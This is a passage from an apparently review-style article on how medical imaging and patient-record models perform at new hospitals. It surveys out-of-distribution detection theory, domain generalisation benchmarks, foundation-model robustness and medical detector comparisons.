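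Detectron, a test by Ginsberg and colleagues, trains new classifiers to agree with the existing model on the training data but disagree with it on the new data. For comparison, it also trains classifiers to disagree with the model on unseen data from the original source. If disagreeing is much easier on the new data, the model may no longer be reliable there. Ginsberg and colleagues report that Detectron outperformed other tests on images and tables of data, particularly with as few as ten new examples. Their proof covers an idealised version of the test and establishes only that the inputs have changed, not how many predictions are wrong.

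Some medical systems make a series of decisions about the same patient. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to these cases and mentions sepsis treatment as a possible use. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, learns from an expert's decisions in one setting and from records in another that show the patients' states but not the expert's decisions. It follows one policy until any of a small set of alternative policies, all consistent with the training records, would act differently. Running Rejectron separately at each step could require much more data as the number of steps grows. SeqRejectron avoids this by checking whole sequences.

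The guarantee covers only the harm that occurs before the system stops. For a patient with sepsis, stopping halfway through treatment is safe only if a doctor can take over immediately.

### When a detector can be learned

The guarantees of PQ learning don't extend to ordinary OOD detectors, which usually have no data from the new domain. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) show that no algorithm with only in-distribution data can approach the best possible detector in its class for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, however large the training set grows. One obstacle is overlap between the two distributions. If a new disease can produce the same scan as a known one, the best decision depends on how common the new disease is, which can't be learned from the training data.

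Even when the two distributions don't overlap, a detector can't always be learned. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks of a fixed design, Fang and colleagues prove that learning is possible across all such pairs of distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They prove similar limits when success is measured by AUROC.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens this result by allowing any detector and any amount of training data. A finite training set always leaves gaps between its scans, and a new scan that falls in a gap could come from an ordinary patient or from one with a new disease. If a share α of test inputs is unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) for every pair of separate familiar and unfamiliar distributions. When α is 10%, this limit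 is 9%, barely below the 10% error rate from accepting every input.

Detection becomes possible under stronger assumptions. Suppose every unfamiliar scan is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A nearest-neighbour detector with threshold τ accepts a scan exactly when it is within τ of a training scan. It therefore never accepts an unfamiliar scan, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove positive results for separate distributions when one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

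Covering the feature space can still take an enormous number of training scans. Five well-placed scans can cover one feature that varies over a range ten times as wide as τ. Covering 20 such features together takes more than 10²⁰ scans, although real scans may occupy only a small part of the space.

Fang and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. In their theory, detection has better prospects when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. A wrist X-ray sent to a lung classifier might meet this condition, but an image of a rare skin disease that looks like a common one wouldn't.

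### How far clinics meet the assumptions

PQ learning assumes that the labelling rule f is the same at both hospitals. This is reasonable if a biopsy settles the diagnosis the same way everywhere, but not if the hospitals use different diagnostic criteria. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a new disease, COVID-19, in a task that separates normal from abnormal lung scans. The labelling rule can cover the new disease because a scan showing COVID-19 is still abnormal. If the classifier has to name the disease and its list doesn't include COVID-19, the true rule is outside the class of rules it can learn, and the guarantee no longer applies.

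The true rule may be outside the class for other reasons too, especially when doctors disagree about labels or the same test results can precede different outcomes. Suppose the best classifier in the class is wrong about 2% of patients at each hospital. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no algorithm can then guarantee both an error rate below 5% at the new hospital and a rejection rate below 5% at the old one. Rejectron also assumes that the developer can find the best classifier in the class for any set of labelled examples, which training a deep network doesn't ensure.

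Even when the guarantee holds, the model may reject inputs from some groups more often than others. Goldwasser and colleagues say that when a group is missing from the training data, it is better to collect more diverse data, even at greater expense.

Unlabelled data are usually the easiest requirement for a hospital to meet, because it can collect scans for several weeks before using the model, without asking doctors to label them. As with domain adaptation, the hospital is then no longer strictly an unseen domain. The guarantee applies to future patients only while their scans follow the same distribution as the collected ones. If the hospital replaces its scanner, it has to collect a new batch and run the algorithm again.

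## How well generalising models hold up at new hospitals

Researchers test whether a model works at a new hospital by keeping that hospital's data out of training and measuring the model's accuracy there, because no theorem can guarantee the result. Such tests used to be rare. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites a review in which only 6% of 516 studies of AI for medical images included external validation. It also reports that, at one fixed threshold, the specificity of a model for finding abnormal chest X-rays (the share of normal X-rays it correctly classified as normal) ranged from 56.6% to 100% across five datasets.

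Kelly and colleagues thought large, varied training sets from many centres might solve the problem for simpler tasks such as image classification. For complex tasks, such as predictions from patient records, they expected models to need some training at each site. Later tests only partly support their hopes for image classification.

### Specialised methods against ordinary training

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but they had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used a benchmark called DomainBed to compare nine methods under the same conditions, including ordinary training on pooled data (ERM), invariant risk minimisation, domain-adversarial training and worst-group training. None of the seven datasets was medical; one has photographs,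 paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The two researchers trained on all but one of the domains in a dataset and tested on the remaining one. They tried 20 combinations of settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen domains. The best method, CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains, averaged 67.2%. Invariant risk minimisation averaged 66.0% and worst-group training 65.5%. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where the researchers compared them. They suspect ERM did well because they used a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and note that some of the other methods might improve with the same changes.

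DomainBed also revealed a problem with earlier comparisons, which is that the results can depend on which data is used to choose each method's settings. Most methods have such settings, including the weight λ on the penalty in invariant risk minimisation. On a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the label, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5% when the researchers chose the settings using labelled data from the test domain. When they used only the training domains, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. A hospital without labelled scans can't choose the settings using its own data, so it wouldn't get invariant risk minimisation's advantage.

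In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison on medical data, again with ERM as one of eight methods. For chest X-rays, they trained networks on about 441,000 images from two American collections and tested them on PadChest, the only one of their four collections from outside the United States. ERM had an average AUROC of 0.862 across eight findings. A network trained on PadChest itself scored 0.894, so moving to a new hospital lowered AUROC by about 0.03. The seven specialised methods did no better than ERM, scoring between 0.794 and 0.857.

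The drop in performance was larger when the networks had to identify only pneumonia. ERM scored 0.718, compared with 0.841 for a network trained on PadChest. CORAL reached 0.756, but ERM's results varied so much between runs that this is weak evidence that CORAL is better. A good average over eight findings can therefore include a much larger drop on one of them.

The researchers also predicted deaths in intensive care, training on patients from three regions of the United States and testing on patients from the South. ERM did at least as well as a model trained on southern patients. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the South was probably not out-of-distribution, so this test can't show whether the specialised methods help.

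The researchers then created a harder shift by adding a false clue to the same records. The clue matched the outcome for 80% to 100% of patients in the training regions but for only 10% in the South. ERM's AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.305, which is worse than chance, and the best specialised method reached only 0.400. When the researchers instead chose the settings on a separate group of patients for whom the clue was right half the time, ERM scored 0.678 and invariant risk minimisation 0.733. Using labelled data from a more informative group improved the results far more than changing the method did.

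Changes over time gave a similar result. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) used intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. A model trained to predict sepsis in patients from 2008 to 2010 had an AUROC up to 0.090 lower for patients from 2017 to 2019. At the thresholds the researchers considered, this meant missing about one more of every 11 patients with sepsis.

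Training on all the records from 2008 to 2016 recovered some of the loss, raising AUROC by up to 0.049. Specialised methods trained on the same years did about as well as ERM, even when the researchers gave some of them up to 1,500 unlabelled records from the later period. A model trained on labelled records from 2017 to 2019 still did better on some outcomes, by up to 0.071. The newer records evidently contained information that the methods could not get from the older ones.

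Zhang and colleagues report that, on the lymph node slides in Camelyon17, both specialised methods tested by Koh and colleagues were more than 10 percentage points less accurate than empirical risk minimisation (ERM). These comparisons date from 2020 to 2022 and do not cover today's large pretrained models, but they show that a training objective designed to produce invariant features may not improve accuracy on a new domain.

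### Equal validation scores, different results

A network can do well in every test its developers can run and still fail on another dataset. In *How Reliable Are Out-of-Distribution Generalization Methods for Medical Image Segmentation?*, Sanner, González and Mukhopadhyay (2021) trained networks to outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, on MRI scans. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes, so a perfect outline scores 100%.

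The researchers used three datasets. HarP has scans of older people, some with Alzheimer's disease; Dryad has scans of healthy young adults; and Decath has scans of healthy adults and people with schizophrenia. They trained each network on two datasets and tested it on the third. They compared an ordinary network with a domain-prediction method, which removes information about the source dataset from the features, much as domain-adversarial training does. A third method combined domain prediction with V-REx, a penalty on differences in loss between the training datasets.

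| Dataset kept out of training | Ordinary network | Domain prediction | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dryad | 81.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| HarP | 69.8% | 72.9% | 73.2% |
| Decath | 65.6% | 69.4% | 46.2% |

The combined method did best on two of the three unseen datasets in the table and worst on the third, Decath. V-REx alone was more reliable. It did at least as well as the ordinary network on all three and was clearly the best on Decath.

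Networks trained in the same way varied widely around these averages. Sanner and colleagues compared two domain-prediction networks trained on different parts, or folds, of HarP and Dryad. One scored 78.9% on Decath and the other 59.9%, although their scores on held-back scans from HarP and Dryad were within one percentage point of each other.

Testing on the held-back scans did not reveal the problem because they came from the same two datasets as the training scans. Both networks had learned to outline the hippocampus on scans of that kind, but the training data did not determine how they would outline it on scans from elsewhere. The same was true of the two labelling rules in the earlier example of dark and bright scans.

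A classifier that tries to tell from a network's features which dataset a scan came from also failed to warn of poor results. In the Decath test, it was right only about half the time for both methods that used domain prediction, which is no better than guessing between two datasets. One of those methods still had the worst result in the table, so features that don't distinguish HarP from Dryad may be unsuitable for Decath, even if the network seems to have learned to ignore a scan's source.

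Adding random noise and uneven brightness to the training images raised the combined method's score on Decath from 46.2% to 74.1%. But the same change made results significantly worse for the other pairs of training datasets, and again the validation scores did not indicate which choice was better.

Ten labelled scans from Decath nearly removed the problem. The researchers used five for training and five for validation, and every method then scored between 86.9% and 88.1%. The ordinary network gained more than 22 points and did at least as well on Decath as any specialised method. This result comes from one small organ, and ten scans might not be enough for a task with many rare findings.

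### Preparing for a known change of image

Some shifts are easier to prepare for because the developer knows what will change. In *DG-TTA*, Weihsbach, Kruse and colleagues (2025) trained networks to outline abdominal organs on CT scans and tested them on MRI scans. An ordinary network trained on CT scans averaged a Dice score of 32.0%, while one trained on MRI scans scored 84.5%.

The researchers changed the training in two ways. They passed each CT scan through a small network with random weights, which changed how bright the tissues appeared, and blended the result with the original. They also replaced the raw image with a description of how small neighbouring patches differ. An organ's edge can produce a similar pattern on CT and MRI even when the organ is bright on one and dark on the other. Together these changes raised the score on MRI to 78.6%, closing nearly 90% of the gap.

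This is a much larger gain than the specialised methods achieved in the earlier benchmarks. The training imitated the change that the network would meet, and an organ's shape is useful on both kinds of scan. A disease that is visible on CT but barely visible on MRI would be harder. Weihsbach and colleagues write that researchers have found no universal, robust method for domain generalisation.

### Pretraining on unlabelled medical images

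When developers can't predict the change, they can pretrain a network on a large number of varied images. Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, tested this approach with a method called REMEDIS, which has three steps:

1. Start with a network trained to classify a very large collection of everyday photographs.
2. Train it on unlabelled medical images with SimCLR, the matching method from the earlier study of rare skin conditions.
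3. Train it on labelled medical images for a particular task.

The baseline skipped the second step. The researchers compared the methods on six tasks, first without training on the new data and then after retraining with all its available labels. The skin results in the table show how often the correct condition was among the model's top three choices. The other results are AUROCs.

| Task and source of the new data | REMEDIS on familiar data | Baseline on new data | REMEDIS on new data | REMEDIS after retraining |
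|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions, Australia | 0.926 | 0.755 | 0.763 | 0.864 |
| Diabetic macular edema, Australia | 0.902 | 0.718 | 0.731 | 0.816 |
| Chest X-rays, another US hospital | 0.833 | 0.785 | 0.798 | 0.835 |
| Cancer in lymph nodes, Austria | 0.954 | 0.791 | 0.876 | 0.958 |
| Colorectal cancer survival, later years | 0.748 | 0.664 | 0.712 | 0.798 |
| Mammograms, United States | 0.870 | 0.711 | 0.725 | 0.750 |

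REMEDIS's medical pretraining improved every result on new data. The gains were 0.085 and 0.048 for the two pathology tasks, but only 0.008 to 0.014 for the other four. Retraining with local labels then added more than the pretraining had in five of the six tasks. The survival task didn't test performance at a new hospital, because its new data came from later patients at the same institution in Graz.

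Azizi and colleagues gave more emphasis to how few local labels REMEDIS needed. Depending on the task, it needed between 1.4% and 33.2% of the local labels to match the best baseline performance using all of them. The paper's introduction gives the lower figure as 6%. For chest X-rays, REMEDIS needed 1,179 labelled local images to reach the lower end of the range reported for clinicians. The baseline needed 2,630, and a network pretrained on a smaller set of photographs needed 11,959.

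REMEDIS reduces the work of adapting a network to a new hospital, which the researchers estimate would save between 193 and 2,878 hours of clinicians' time per task. It could save years when the label is an outcome such as five-year survival, because a hospital has to wait that long to learn it. REMEDIS also reduces the loss in performance when the network isn't adapted, but the network still did better with local labels on all six tasks.

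### Foundation models for scans and patient records

Foundation models extend this approach to larger collections and more tasks. In radiology and eye care, many of them learn from images paired with written reports. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the robustness of such models under distribution shift as "poorly tested". Of the 13 representative studies it audits, five list MIMIC-CXR, a chest X-ray collection from one Boston hospital, as the only dataset tested. Good results on that dataset don't show how a model would perform at other hospitals.

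Mehmood and colleagues mention RET-CLIP, which learned from retinal photographs and diagnostic reports and could classify abnormalities without further training on labelled examples. That suits a hospital with no labels, but it doesn't show that the model works equally well with another camera or population. REMEDIS was tested more directly. Its macular edema model, trained on labelled photographs from Thailand, did only slightly better than the baseline in Australia, even though its pretraining had included more than 2 million retinal photographs.

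The evidence for patient records is more encouraging, although it concerns changes over time. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, pretrained models on the records of up to 1.8 million patients at Stanford. The models learned to predict which medical codes, such as those for diagnoses and prescriptions, would appear on a patient's next recorded day. The researchers then kept the pretrained network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its features to predict outcomes such as death or readmission.

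On tasks where accuracy declined over time, average AUROC fell by 3% after five to nine years with the best type of foundation model and by 7% with a model that used only counts of medical codes. Larger pretraining sets gave better results, but the largest also included more recent patients, which may explain some of the improvement. All the patients came from one medical centre, so the study doesn't show whether the foundation model would keep its advantage at a hospital that records diagnoses differently.

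### Hospital signatures in pathology models

The most detailed evidence on what these models learn about hospitals comes from pathology. A pathology foundation model turns a small image of tissue into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Developers then train a classifier on the embeddings. Ideally, images of the same disease would have similar embeddings whichever hospital they came from.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested this with ten models. They chose 2,000 images covering five cancer types and five medical centres from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and calculated a robustness index:

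R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre),

with both counts summed over all the images. If an average image had 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre, R would be 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, below the 0.84 of its predecessor, Phikon.

A simple classifier could identify the centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83.0%. A classifier can ignore information it doesn't need, so this doesn't by itself make the diagnoses wrong. But the centre may also be a clue to the diagnosis, for example if one centre supplied mostly cancers and another mostly benign tissue. A classifier that relies on the staining can then fail at a new hospital, as the earlier model that relied on technicians' markers did.

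The researchers found that their classifier confused different cancers because the slides came from the same centre. The classifier chose the most common cancer type among an image's nearest neighbours, so the researchers could examine the neighbours responsible for each mistake. They did this for breast and colon cancers, which each had images from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours responsible would have come from the same centre as the misclassified image. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did.

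This experiment doesn't measure accuracy at an unseen hospital, because the classifier's training images came from the same five centres. A new hospital would have no images in the training set to cause this mistake, though its slides might resemble those of another centre. The index is also a poor measure of accuracy. R is 1 for a model that gives the average image 45 neighbours of each kind and for one that gives it 15 of each, but the first model would be much better at identifying cancer.

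A later benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres in three datasets, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues evaluated 20 foundation models on PathoROB. Robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. Accuracy still dropped across centres after the researchers both standardised the stain colours and adjusted the embeddings to remove differences between centres.

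*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) applies another measure of robustness to 20 models. The models' robustness rankings on three benchmarks had a correlation of about 0.90, which suggests that a model's robustness doesn't depend much on the choice of dataset.

Developers can reduce the signature after pretraining. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that such fine-tuning raised the PathoROB score of every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. The scores converged towards 0.9, so the weakest models gained the most. On the TCGA images, neighbouring embeddings became slightly less likely to share a biological class, a small loss of useful information. These results measure embeddings, so a hospital would still need to know whether diagnoses on its own slides improve.

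### Which shifts broad training has handled

Training on broad data has worked best when the new images look different but still contain the same evidence. Varying the brightness of CT scans prepared a network for MRI because the organs kept their shapes. Differences in stains and scanners pose a similar problem for pathology models, and REMEDIS made its largest gain on lymph node slides from another country. That test also switched from breast cancer to colorectal cancer, so the model handled more than a change in staining. Hospital signatures remain, so even this kind of shift is only partly solved.

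Broad training has helped less when the patients and the way a clinic selects or diagnoses them change too. The skin model, familiar with data from an American online dermatology service, was tested at Australian skin cancer clinics, where the labels came from biopsies instead of a panel of dermatologists. Its result was 0.163 lower than on familiar data, and medical pretraining added only 0.008. Some of this loss may come from harder cases. On American mammograms, for instance, REMEDIS reached 0.750 even after retraining on all the local labels, so much of its fall from 0.870 can't be due to a lack of local training data.

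A clue that reverses its meaning at a new hospital remains a serious problem. In the intensive-care test with the false clue, no specialised method came close to the accuracy of a model trained without that clue. Large pretrained models might rely less on such clues, but the pathology results show that their features can still identify the hospital almost perfectly, so a classifier trained on them could use that information.

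Most of these tests measure how well a model ranks patients or outlines organs, so they don't show whether a decision threshold chosen at one hospital suits another. A hospital may still need its own labelled cases to reset the threshold.

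## How well detectors find the inputs that cause errors

A detector can protect patients from the errors a model still makes at a new hospital only if it rejects the inputs the model gets wrong. Researchers distinguish far-OOD inputs, such as a wrist X-ray sent to a lung classifier, from near-OOD inputs, such as a new lung disease that resembles a known one. Detectors often catch far-OOD inputs but do much worse on near-OOD ones, where a mistake is also harder for a doctor to notice.

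Li and colleagues think this weakness comes from the usual way of building detectors. A classifier learns what it needs to separate its own classes, and a detector that relies on the classifier's features or logits can't use anything the classifier didn't learn.

### What a classifier doesn't learn

Li and colleagues trained a network on small images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. A network can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. If a classifier has only learned to separate pneumonia from healthy lungs, its features for tuberculosis might similarly overlap with those for pneumonia.

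The researchers then measured the problem on four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. They used three sets of unfamiliar images: textures, photographs of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD. Many older test sets changed both the classes and the images' general appearance, so a detector could score well by responding to appearance alone. ImageNet-OOD separates these two changes more cleanly.

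For each network and set of unfamiliar images, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using labelled examples of both. A real detector has no such examples. Where even the oracle confuses the two groups, they attribute the error to indistinguishable features.

Irrelevant features are a second source of error. The Mahalanobis score adds up distances in every direction of the feature space, but only a few directions may separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The researchers looked for those directions by applying principal component analysis to the features of both sets of images together, and kept the number of components that gave the best result. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

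Suppose the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 0.70, the best choice of features raises it to 0.82, and the oracle reaches 0.90. Of the 0.30 missing from a perfect score, indistinguishable features account for 0.10, irrelevant features for 0.12, and other weaknesses of the method for 0.08.

For the two vision transformers, irrelevant features accounted for nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. But a developer can't remove these features without knowing what the unfamiliar images will look like. For one transformer, the directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on the other two sets.

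Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible, which is a little too strong. Their oracle is linear and uses only the layer just before the output, so a non-linear detector, or one that also uses earlier layers, might find differences that the oracle misses.

### Confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs

Scores based on logits can also miss unfamiliar images because a classifier can be confident about an image from none of its classes. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on the same three sets of unfamiliar images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the maximum softmax probability missed 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average. The energy score and two similar scores each missed more than 60%.

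A detector this weak would be little help to the hospital in the first section, which had 1,000 scans. It would reject about 34 of the 100 scans of the new disease and 45 of the 900 scans of known diseases, so more than half of its rejections would be scans of diseases the classifier knows. It would accept the other 66 scans of the new disease, which the classifier is certain to get wrong.

Familiar images can also produce low confidence. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label may be correct. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues judge the scores by whether they identify images from a different distribution, rather than mistakes. For someone who wants to reject likely errors, low confidence in an ambiguous image may still be a useful warning.

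One language experiment used a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A detector based on softmax confidence failed to reject 95.6% of examples from SNLI, a dataset that poses the same task with sentences from image captions. The sentences come from a new source, but the three possible answers are the same, so the model may be right about many of the examples the detector missed.

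### Larger models and other remedies

Detectors work better on larger networks with broader pretraining. Softmax confidence missed 83.2% of ImageNet-OOD images with ResNet-18, a small network, and 56.2% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest network tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale image data. When the largest logit was the score, the miss rate fell from 84.6% to 44.8% between the same two networks. Scale reduced the errors of both the oracle and the practical detectors, but even with the largest network, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect, and the best practical detector did worse than the oracle.

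Among 54 networks, those that classified ImageNet images more accurately were usually better at detection too. But developers had pretrained some of the best ones on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplies the images in ImageNet-OOD. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on the supposedly unfamiliar classes. A hospital can't expect the same benefit for a disease that is absent from all the networks' training data.

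Other remedies, such as ensembles, have narrower uses. Disagreement among the trained models in an ensemble reflects uncertainty about the right parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, whether or not new classes exist. In a related test, Li and colleagues estimated this uncertainty for a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and detection got worse as they added training data.

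Another experiment added an "unseen" class. The network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of unseen objects. It correctly treated bottles and cans as unseen, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers. Combining features and logits helped on textures but had no consistent advantage on the other sets.

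### Why a good density model can be a poor detector

A density model doesn't depend on what the classifier learned, but the likelihood it estimates is only part of what a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [P(OOD) / P(ID)] × [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)].

The density model supplies only p(x | ID). Without knowing how likely x is under the new distribution, nobody can calculate the ratio.

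Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement. Familiar and unfamiliar values both follow normal distributions with variance 1, with means of 0 and 2 respectively. A perfect model of the familiar data gives 2 and −2 the same score because they are equally far from 0. Yet a value of 2 is about 7 times as likely under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while a value of −2 is about 400 times less likely. The perfect model's AUROC is 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, approaches 0.921, the best AUROC possible here, but only because it gives higher scores to larger values and the unfamiliar values happen to be larger on average.

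The same conflict appeared with real images. The Mahalanobis score is equivalent to a density model with one normal distribution per class. As the researchers made this model fit familiar ImageNet features less well, it became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. They also tested a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. Although it was trained only on ImageNet, it often reconstructed noisy pictures of textures accurately, so its reconstruction loss failed to identify them as unfamiliar. The loss was reasonably good at identifying the photographs of plants and animals as unfamiliar.

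A density model may also respond to distinctions that don't matter. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and an accurate model will rate every dog as less familiar than every cat, which doesn't help to detect other animals.

### Unfamiliar images in medicine

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020), an early comparison, showed the difference between far and near inputs. It tested detectors on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and lymph node slides, and divided unfamiliar images into three groups: unrelated images, images of the right kind that were taken or prepared incorrectly, and images of diseases missing from training.

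For the X-rays and retinal photographs, many detectors handled the first two groups adequately. To test the third group on chest X-rays, the researchers removed four findings from the training data: an enlarged heart, nodules, masses and pneumothorax (air around the lung). No detector was significantly more accurate than chance at recognising these findings as unfamiliar across all the repeated trials, even though the researchers had set up the detectors with examples of some unfamiliar findings before testing them on others.

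Gutbrod and colleagues later tested 24 detectors on three medical tasks, using 14 datasets. Besides the Alzheimer's classifier from the first section, they trained one network to recognise dividing cells in tumour tissue and another to recognise instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. All 24 detectors work with an existing classifier without retraining it. The table gives the AUROC for four of them.

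| Task and unfamiliar images | Mahalanobis, many layers | Mahalanobis, one layer | ViM | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells: other scanners | 0.992 | 0.586 | 0.597 | 0.534 |
| Tumour cells: mainly other tumours | 0.918 | 0.632 | 0.627 | 0.559 |
| Tumour cells: other medical uses | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.848 | 0.809 |
| Instruments: smoke in the image | 0.651 | 0.560 | 0.724 | 0.320 |
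| Instruments: other operations or tools | 0.971 | 0.765 | 0.811 | 0.502 |
| Instruments: bowel polyps and eye surgery | 0.985 | 0.515 | 0.553 | 0.325 |
| Brain MRI: other scanner or MRI type | 1.000 | 0.963 | 0.988 | 0.370 |
| Brain MRI: stroke, tumours or CT | 0.995 | 0.962 | 0.984 | 0.535 |
| Brain MRI: heart and abdomen | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.785 |

Far-OOD images weren't always easy to detect. For the surgical classifier, softmax confidence did worse than chance on images of bowel polyps and eye surgery, because it was usually higher for them than for the gallbladder images. The classifier's average confidence was 79% when it identified a grasper in familiar videos, but 94% when it gave that label to instruments in robotic kidney surgery on pigs. Detectors that used only features generally did better than those that used only logits. Gutbrod and colleagues found the opposite on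 everyday photographs, so a developer shouldn't choose a medical detector by its ranking on ImageNet.

The Mahalanobis score that combines many layers looks far better than the others, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its results may be misleading. It learned how to weight the layers from examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. It also relied heavily on changes in appearance. It almost perfectly separated the original tumour cells from those of another species imaged on a different scanner at a different institution, but its performance fell sharply when the cells came from another human tumour and the scanner and institution stayed the same.

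A detector with a high AUROC in this table can still miss the classifier's mistakes, as with the perfect detector of the new hospital. The Alzheimer's classifier made many mistakes on familiar scans, where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.737.

Broad pretraining on images and text hasn't solved the near cases either. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested models that diagnose an image by comparing it with written descriptions. In one test, the known classes were normal retinas and diabetic retinopathy, and the unfamiliar images showed glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration. Other tests used lung tissue and chest X-rays.

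The best detector of new diseases for each model had an AUROC of only 0.741 for FLAIR (eye images), 0.779 for UniMedCLIP (general medicine) and 0.695 for QuiltNet (pathology). All three detectors were trained on 50 examples of each known class.

No method was best for every kind of shift. With FLAIR, a standard confidence score did worse than chance on photographs from a camera with a much wider view of the retina, with an AUROC of 0.424. Describing the known diagnoses in more detail raised this to 0.877. But with UniMedCLIP, the same change lowered the AUROC for unrelated everyday photographs from 0.629 to 0.351. A hospital that chose a detector for its performance on a new camera could end up with one that accepts photographs unrelated to medicine.

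### Why ink colour affects detection

Smoke in the surgical videos was hard to detect partly because it often appeared away from the instruments. The classifier's training gave it little pressure to represent the background, so smoke there barely changed its features. Missing the smoke in such images may be harmless if the instrument is still clearly visible.

Anthony and colleagues found a related effect when they tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks. Most methods were better at finding artefacts that resembled the part of the image the classifier used. They labelled the colours of artefacts in 11,355 images from three public datasets. On skin lesions, which are mostly reddish, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. This is surprising, because one would expect artefacts to be easier to detect the less they look like the familiar lesions.

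Red and black artefacts might have differed in other ways, so the researchers tested whether colour itself was responsible. They digitally recoloured the colour charts that clinics place beside lesions in photographs. Most detectors were still worse at finding charts whose new colour was unlike the lesions'. In another experiment, they trained a classifier to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on a chest X-ray, and added small squares to the test images. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts and retrained the classifier, dark squares became easier to detect.

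This seems to happen because the Mahalanobis score gives less weight to directions in which the training images vary a lot. Suppose red ink moves an image's features by 3 units in a direction where the training images have a standard deviation of 1, and black ink moves them by 6 units in a direction where the standard deviation is 6. Red ink then adds (3/1)² = 9 to the score, while black ink adds (6/6)² = 1, even though black ink moves the features twice as far.

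Anthony and colleagues found that directions in the network's feature space with more variation in the training data tended to be more sensitive to ink colour, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Feature-based detectors had an average AUROC 7.1 percentage points lower for artefacts unlike the lesions than for artefacts resembling them, compared with a drop of 1.5 points for confidence-based detectors.

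The poorly detected colours also reduced accuracy. Purple ink, another colour unlike the lesions, caused the large loss described earlier, and black ink lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points. Across ink colours, the loss of accuracy correlated only weakly (0.39) with the Mahalanobis score's AUROC, so how easily the detector found a colour was a poor guide to how much that colour reduced accuracy.

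### When known and unknown classes shift together

Most detection benchmarks compare ordinary images of known classes with images of something new. At a new hospital, a different scanner may change every image, so the detector would have to pick out a new disease when scans of known diseases look unfamiliar too.

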